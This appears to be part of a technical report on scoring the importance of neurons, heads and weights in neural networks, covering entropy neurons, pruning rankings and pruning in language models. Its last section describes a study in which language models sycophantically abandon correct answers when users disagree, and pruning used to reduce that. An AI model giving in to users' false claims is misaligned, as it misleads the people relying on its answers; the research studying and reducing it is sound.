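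Single-neuron scores may still identify a few important neurons. A rank correlation over all neurons depends mostly on the great majority, whose effects are too small to measure, so it could be low even if a few neurons stand out. In another of Mishra's experiments, removing the 1% of neurons with the highest importance raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups of 1% to 10% raised it by at most 0.085, which suggests that some neurons do stand out. If Mishra chose the top 1% by single-neuron scores, as the description implies, those scores were enough to identify important neurons, even though they could not be used to order the rest. The scores were gradient estimates, and their rank correlation with the effects of actual removal was 0.65, too low to pass the paper's own check.

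In the same experiment, Mishra tested whether some neurons matter specifically for reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning. Removing the top 1% of neurons by this difference raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, less than the 0.70 from removing the top 1% by plain importance. The loss also rose less at 5% and 10%. For attention heads, the ranking by this difference was about as far from the ranking by plain importance as its versions from two halves of the data were from each other. The neurons and heads that matter for reasoning in these models are therefore largely the ones that matter in general.

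### Neurons that regulate confidence

The entropy neurons described earlier show that single neurons can have measurable effects on the loss. They adjust how confident the model is in each next-token prediction, and Stolfo and colleagues traced this effect to the final layer normalisation. Ignoring constants, the logits are

$$z = \frac{W x}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $x$ is the model's final internal state, $\sigma(x)$ is its spread and $W$ is the matrix that turns the state into logits. $W$ almost ignores certain directions, including about 12 of the 768 in GPT-2 Small. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions, so they barely change $Wx$ but increase $\sigma(x)$.

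Suppose the rest of the state has a spread of 4 and the neuron adds 3 at right angles to it. The total spread is 5, so the neuron multiplies every logit by 4/5. In the John-and-Mary example, this changes the logits from 4.375, 0 and 2.5 to 3.5, 0 and 2. "Mary" remains the top token. The table scores the neuron for each possible next token.

| Token that actually follows | Direct effect on its logit | Importance for the loss |
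|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0 | −0.072 |
| "the" | 0 | +0.303 |
| "John" | 0 | +0.803 |

The direct effect, which holds the spread fixed, is zero regardless of what follows. Exact removal with the logit difference as the target gives −0.875, which makes the neuron look harmful. Only the loss-based measure shows that the neuron raises the loss a little when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is wrong.

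Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once with the spread free to change and once with it fixed. The two effects on the loss were about the same for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of these six, the direct effect, measured with the spread fixed, was only a small fraction of the total. The results are absolute changes in loss, so they show that the neurons affect the loss but not whether they lower it on average.

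Baroni and colleagues report the missing sign of the change in loss. In GPT-2 Medium, removing any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the average loss. In the version without layer normalisation, removing them had no effect, as the mechanism predicts. That version was also overconfident. Its output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, which lies outside the reported confidence interval) to 0.034.

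Baroni and colleagues also measured the error in direct-effect calculations for ordinary components. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the usual calculation holds the spread used in layer normalisation fixed, and its estimate of the effect on the correct token's logit was off by 49% of the average true effect. The error was zero in the model without layer normalisation.

Overconfidence can severely distort an average loss. On one large collection of text, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 2.4 and a version without layer normalisation had an average of 130.2, although their median losses were 1.01 and 1.09. Baroni and colleagues attribute the gap between the averages to a very small number of sequences on which the modified model was confidently wrong. An importance score averaged over such text would mostly measure each unit's effect on those few sequences.

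Later studies found entropy neurons in newer models. *INTRYGUE* (2026) ablated 30 of them in each of three models as they answered questions, and the entropy of the output fell each time, while ablating 50 random neurons changed almost nothing. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) examined whether such neurons restrain a model from copying what it has just read. They gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked them to complete the same sentence.

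Tighidet and colleagues ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5. The model then switched to the false answer on 2.5% of the prompts where it had given neither that answer nor the one it had learned in training, compared with 0.3% after ablating random neurons. Where it had given the learned answer, it switched on 0.4% of prompts, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The neurons do restrain copying, but they seldom determine the answer, which fits their role in adjusting confidence.

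Stolfo and colleagues used large output weights to identify entropy neurons, reasoning that training penalises large weights and would keep them only if they were useful. Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons. A ranking by weight size could therefore discard them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* searched only the quarter of neurons with the largest weights, so it may have missed some entropy neurons.

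Stolfo and colleagues describe a second kind of confidence-regulating neuron, which shifts every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the model's output closer to actual token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. The neuron would look like a detector for a particular rare word if it were scored only by its effect on that word. Its effect on the loss over many positions measures its contribution to the whole distribution.

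## Pruning with loss-based and confidence-based rankings

Pruning follows much the same procedure whichever score supplies the ranking:

1. Choose the data on which to score the units.
2. Score every unit, and put the scores from different layers on a common scale.
3. Remove the units with the lowest scores, along with any connections that no longer lead anywhere.
4. Stop there, or score the remaining units again and return to step 3.
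5. Retrain the smaller network after each round, once at the end, or not at all.

One-shot pruning removes units only once, using scores that describe the effect of removing each unit while all the others are still in place. Iterative pruning recomputes the scores between rounds of removal, so it can detect that a unit has become important because the units that could compensate for its loss are gone. Vadera and Ameen describe a 2015 study by Han and colleagues in which pruning weights over several rounds worked better than removing the same share at once. Rescoring cannot restore a weight that turns out to matter only after its removal, but a later method, Dynamic Network Surgery, allows such weights to return. It cut the number of weights in AlexNet by a factor of more than 17, compared with 9 for Han and colleagues.

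Pruning by signed scores removes harmful units first because their scores are negative, while pruning by absolute values can leave them until late. Replacing negative scores with zero gives harmful units the same score as units that do nothing.

### Putting layers on a common scale

Suppose the units in one layer score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and those in another score 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Pruning the lower half of the units by raw score would delete the whole second layer and disconnect the input from the output. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, saw this happen when they pruned by weight size or gradient without rescaling.

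The usual remedy is to divide each score by the L2 norm of its layer's scores. Both layers in the example then have scores of 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27. This prevents the break, but it also discards the difference in scale between the layers. If the raw scores were exact changes in loss, removing units from the second layer would change the loss less than removing units from the first, at least when they are removed one at a time.

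*Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) ranks neurons within each layer and removes the same share from every layer, so it never compares neurons across layers. This cannot delete a whole layer, but it treats every layer as having the same share of neurons the model can do without.

### What a pruning curve can test

A pruning curve plots a network's loss or accuracy against the number of units removed. Removing the highest-ranked units first tests the top of a ranking, and removing the lowest-ranked first tests the bottom, which matters more for pruning. Removing units in random order gives a baseline for comparison.

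A ranking can produce ideal pruning curves even if it orders most units arbitrarily. Suppose a network has 100 units, of which it needs ten. If a score ranks those ten highest and orders the other 90 at random, pruning from the top will destroy the network after ten removals, while pruning from the bottom will leave it intact for 90. Removing ten units at random would hit at least one of the needed units 67% of the time. Rankings by loss and by confidence could both place the ten needed units at the top and produce identical curves, yet order the other 90 differently.

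The measure on the vertical axis can also favour one ranking. In the earlier two-image example, a loss ranking first removes unit A, which slightly improves the prediction for an easy image, while a confidence ranking first removes unit B, which slightly improves the prediction for a hard one. Each ranking does better on its own measure, and both give the same accuracy. Reporting only the loss after pruning therefore favours the loss ranking. It can also miss serious damage to accuracy, as Mishra found when pruning reasoning models by their loss on answer tokens.

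Retraining can hide the differences between rankings. Vadera and Ameen describe experiments by Liu and colleagues, who pruned image networks and then retrained them from random weights. When they fixed the number of channels to remove from each layer in advance, the retrained networks did at least as well as those that kept their trained weights. The choice of channels had therefore contributed nothing, since the retrained networks kept only the layer sizes. When they pruned single weights on ImageNet, however, fine-tuning did better than retraining from random weights. The study of oracle pruning mentioned earlier also found that a low loss straight after pruning may not predict performance after retraining. A curve without retraining is the better test of a ranking, while a curve with retraining shows how much the ranking would help someone who plans to retrain.

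### Relevance from the class output

Yeom and colleagues compared a score based on the class output with scores based on the loss. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with a relevance of 1 at the output for the true class and passes it back through the network. Unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\,R_j ,$$

where $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero. If three units contribute 3, 1 and −2 to unit $j$, they receive 75%, 25% and none of its relevance.

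The score depends on the true label but not on the network's confidence. The total relevance is 1 for every image, whether or not the network classifies it correctly, and a unit is never penalised for supporting a wrong answer. In the Mars rover example, the example unit and its twin supply equal parts of the drill-hole logit, so each gets 0.5 on a photograph of a drill hole and 0 on any other. If 18% of photographs show drill holes, the example unit averages 0.09, whether it is active only on drill holes or on every photograph. Under the loss ranking, the first version scored +0.157 and the second −0.364.

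In the main experiments, Yeom and colleagues removed 5% of a network's filters at a time and retrained after each round. The next table gives test accuracy for three of their scores. The first-order score is the absolute value of the change in loss, as estimated by Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 method. The last column shows how much more computation the network pruned by relevance needed than the one pruned by first-order loss.

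| Network and data set | Filters removed | Before pruning | Weight size | First-order loss | Relevance | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.59% | 82.07% | 83.00% | 83.99% | 49% |
| VGG-16, Event 8 | 55% | 95.95% | 90.19% | 91.79% | 93.29% | 45% |
| VGG-16, Oxford Flower 102 | 70% | 82.26% | 71.84% | 72.11% | 74.59% | 89% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.04% | 93.36% | 93.29% | 93.42% | 22% |
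| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.28% | 80.17% | 80.26% | 85.38% | 23% |
| ResNet-50, Event 8 | 55% | 96.17% | 88.27% | 87.55% | 94.22% | 25% |
| ResNet-50, Cats and Dogs | 60% | 98.42% | 97.02% | 96.33% | 98.03% | 20% |

Relevance gave the highest accuracy in every row, but the networks were matched only on their number of filters. If they were matched on computation, relevance's lead would probably be smaller, and its small leads on VGG-16 might disappear.

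The difference in computation arises because pruning by relevance removed more filters near the output, where each filter needs less computation. This may be partly because the total relevance is the same in every layer. VGG-16 has 64 filters in each of its first two layers and 512 in each of its last six. If the relevance in each layer sums to 1, the average filter gets 1/64 in the early layers and 1/512 in the late ones. Late filters then tend to be removed first, even if they are no less useful.

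Without retraining, the gaps were much larger. Yeom and colleagues cut networks trained on ImageNet down to three randomly chosen classes, using ten images per class for scoring, and repeated this with 20 selections of classes. At some pruning rates, relevance beat the first-order loss score by as much as 9.6 points on VGG-16, 61.8 on ResNet-18 and 51.8 on ResNet-50. It beat weight size by as much as 27.1, 48.3 and 30.2 points on the same three networks.

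### Why the target cannot take the credit

The two scores differ in estimation method as well as target, so these results do not show that the class output is a better target than the loss. Relevance propagation follows positive contributions through the network, and its scores add up to the same total in every layer. The competing score multiplied activations by the gradient of the loss, took absolute values and then rescaled each layer.

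The small number of images may have hurt the loss score especially, because the slope of the loss is small on images the network has learned well. If nine images have a confidence of 0.99 and a tenth has 0.50, the tenth image contributes about 85% of the total slope. With relevance, each image contributes 10% of the total, so replacing one image should change the ranking less.

A test on small networks fits this explanation. Yeom and colleagues trained networks with 3,000 hidden neurons on three artificial data sets, then scored the neurons repeatedly, drawing ten new examples per class each time. Two lists of the 250 most important neurons shared 93% to 94% of their members on average when ranked by relevance, but only 46% to 51% when ranked by first-order loss. At the bottom of the rankings, the two methods were about equally consistent. Yeom and colleagues attribute the instability of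 the loss rankings to gradients that jump when a ReLU unit switches on or off. Uneven weighting of the examples could also contribute.

The same experiment shows that a good pruning curve reveals little about how neurons should be ranked. Removing a third of the neurons by relevance or by weight size preserved accuracy on the training data well. Yet the first 250 neurons that each method would remove overlapped by only 0.2% to 9.8%, while two random lists would overlap by about 8.3%. Many different sets of neurons could be removed from the networks with little loss of training accuracy.

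A fairer comparison of targets would multiply each activation by the gradient of the true class's logit and use the same images, absolute values and rescaling as the loss score, so that only the target differs. Comparing this logit-based score with relevance would show how much the estimation method matters.

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) later tuned the settings of attribution methods specifically for pruning in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*. They report that this compressed VGG, ResNet and vision transformer networks further than earlier work had, while keeping high accuracy on ImageNet. This improvement is evidence that the method of estimating importance matters, but not that the class output is the right target.

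Relevance also depends on how the network is implemented. Yeom and colleagues had to merge each batch normalisation layer of their ResNets into the convolution before it, although this doesn't change the network's predictions. Actually removing a given unit would change the loss by the same amount in either version.

### Weight size and spectral importance

Pruning by weight size needs no data, and it did nearly as well as the first-order loss score in several rows of the table. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* tests the assumption that larger weights matter more. The paper uses "neurons" to mean single weights. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth by importance to accuracy were also in the top tenth by size, compared with 10% expected by chance.

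Weight size therefore carries some information, but this test may understate how much. Deleting one weight from a large network usually changes few or none of its answers, so many weights have nearly the same measured importance and their order is largely arbitrary. Measuring the change in loss instead would separate them more finely.

The study also deleted weights in groups and retrained the network. Deleting the largest tenth of weights left accuracy 10% to 20% below its original level, even after retraining. Most of this lasting damage came from deleting a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights, and the network recovered almost fully from the deletion of other bands within the largest tenth. This supports protecting the very largest weights but gives little reason to rank the rest by size.

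Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, uses neither weights nor loss. The method builds one graph that connects neurons whose inputs vary in similar ways across examples, and a second graph based on their outputs. It then solves

$$L_{\text{in}}v = \lambda L_{\text{out}}v ,$$

where the two matrices describe the connections in the graphs. The solutions with the largest $\lambda$ identify where the two graphs differ most. A neuron scores high if its relations with its neighbours contribute strongly to these differences. Wang removes low-scoring neurons over several rounds, rescoring each time, and retrains only once at the end.

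On LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, removing groups of high-scoring units lowered accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than removing low-scoring groups. The difference was highly statistically significant but small. The test compared only groups chosen by Wang's score, so it does not show whether the loss would have separated units better. The score also does not account for anything after the neuron's layer, so a neuron could rank high even if no later layer used its output and removing it would leave the loss unchanged.

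### Pruning language models

Retraining a large language model takes so much computation that many pruning methods avoid it. One common rule multiplies the size of each weight by the activation that enters it, and removes the weights with the smallest products for each output. The rule uses no labels, but it has a close connection to the loss. Let $\delta_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the total input of unit $j$. The first-order importance of the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is

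$$-w_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = -w_{ij}\,a_i\,\delta_j .$$

For a single token, all weights entering unit $j$ share the same $\delta_j$, so ranking them by $|w_{ij}a_i|$ gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute first-order change in loss. The two orders can differ after averaging over many tokens, because the loss score counts tokens more heavily when the unit's input strongly affects the loss. Comparing weights that enter different units also requires $\delta_j$, which the simpler rule leaves out.

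Pruning can also combine loss with weight magnitude. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks one attention head at a time and measures the expected rise in loss on a task, which is how this report defines importance. It then converts the head scores into scores for single weights and prunes by magnitude under one budget for the whole model. The head scores determine which heads to protect, and magnitude helps to choose weights within them. But because each head is masked while the others remain in place, two heads that can replace each other may both look dispensable.

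Other methods for language models measure contributions to the output. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* sums each neuron's attributions over the examples of one task, then prunes without retraining. It reports better results than other pruning methods in most cases, especially in the decoder, which generates text. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, extend relevance propagation to large language models.

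### Pruning to change a behaviour

Pruning can also target an unwanted behaviour. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied factual sycophancy, in which a language model abandons an answer it would otherwise get right because the user seems to disagree. They pruned the weights that supported this behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested whether the models also became less willing to accept useful corrections.

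For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it had given in to the user. They then scored every eligible weight $w$ by

$$S(w) = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the sycophantic response. This is the usual first-order importance, but here a high score marks a weight to remove, because deleting it should make the unwanted response less likely. The sign is essential, since absolute values would also select weights that hold the behaviour back.

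To limit side effects, Shapira and colleagues computed a second score on 512 neutral examples. This score averages absolute changes, because a large change in either direction could disrupt behaviour they wanted to keep. They protected the top 0.005% of weights in each matrix by this score, then converted the remaining weights' sycophancy scores to percentile ranks within each matrix. They set the 1,000 highest-ranked weights to zero in one step, without rescoring or retraining. Percentile ranks make scores comparable across matrices, but pruning by them removes nearly the same share of weights from each matrix, regardless of where the behaviour is concentrated.

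Scoring by confidence instead of loss would probably have made little difference here. Each response was the model's top choice among four or five options. If those options held nearly all the probability, the response had a probability of at least about 0.2, so the factor $1/p$ that separates the two targets was between 1 and about 5. On data that include confident mistakes, this factor can be far larger.

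Adding up the scores of the 1,000 weights predicts their joint effect only to first order, because the sum omits the second-derivative terms described earlier, including those for interactions between weights. Suppose two weights of 1 lie one after the other on a path that adds 1 to a logit. Deleting either removes the whole contribution, so each has a first-order effect of 1 on the logit. Their effects sum to 2, but deleting both removes only 1. When weights can compensate for each other's deletion, the sum is instead smaller than the joint effect. Shapira and colleagues note that deleting very few weights does not guarantee that the omitted terms are small, so they used the scores only to select weights and measured the effects by deleting them.

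The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model gave in to the user.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, new questions | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Same wording, new data set | 58.9% | 39.0% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| User objects after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| User gives a reason for the wrong answer | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

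As a control, Shapira and colleagues deleted 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices. This changed none of these rates by more than 0.5 points, so the effect depended on which weights they chose. Deleting the chosen weights mostly preserved other abilities, but Qwen's score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. Random deletion lowered it only to 67.5%.

The pruning also made the models less responsive to useful corrections. In one test, a source described as reliable gave the right answer to a question the model had answered wrongly. This correction raised Llama's log-odds for the right answer by 6.14 before pruning and by 2.86 afterwards, a reduction of 53%. The effect of a user's false claim, which the pruning was meant to reduce, fell by only 35%, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen, the effect of the correction fell by 25% and that of the false claim by 42%.

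To find out why, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The new set shared 38.8% of its 1,000 weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Sets chosen for recalling facts shared about 1% with the sycophancy set, while repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 84.7% and 69.9%. The neutral examples included no useful corrections, so the second score did not directly protect the weights that support them. Adding such corrections might preserve more of this ability, but protecting the shared weights could also leave more sycophancy in place.
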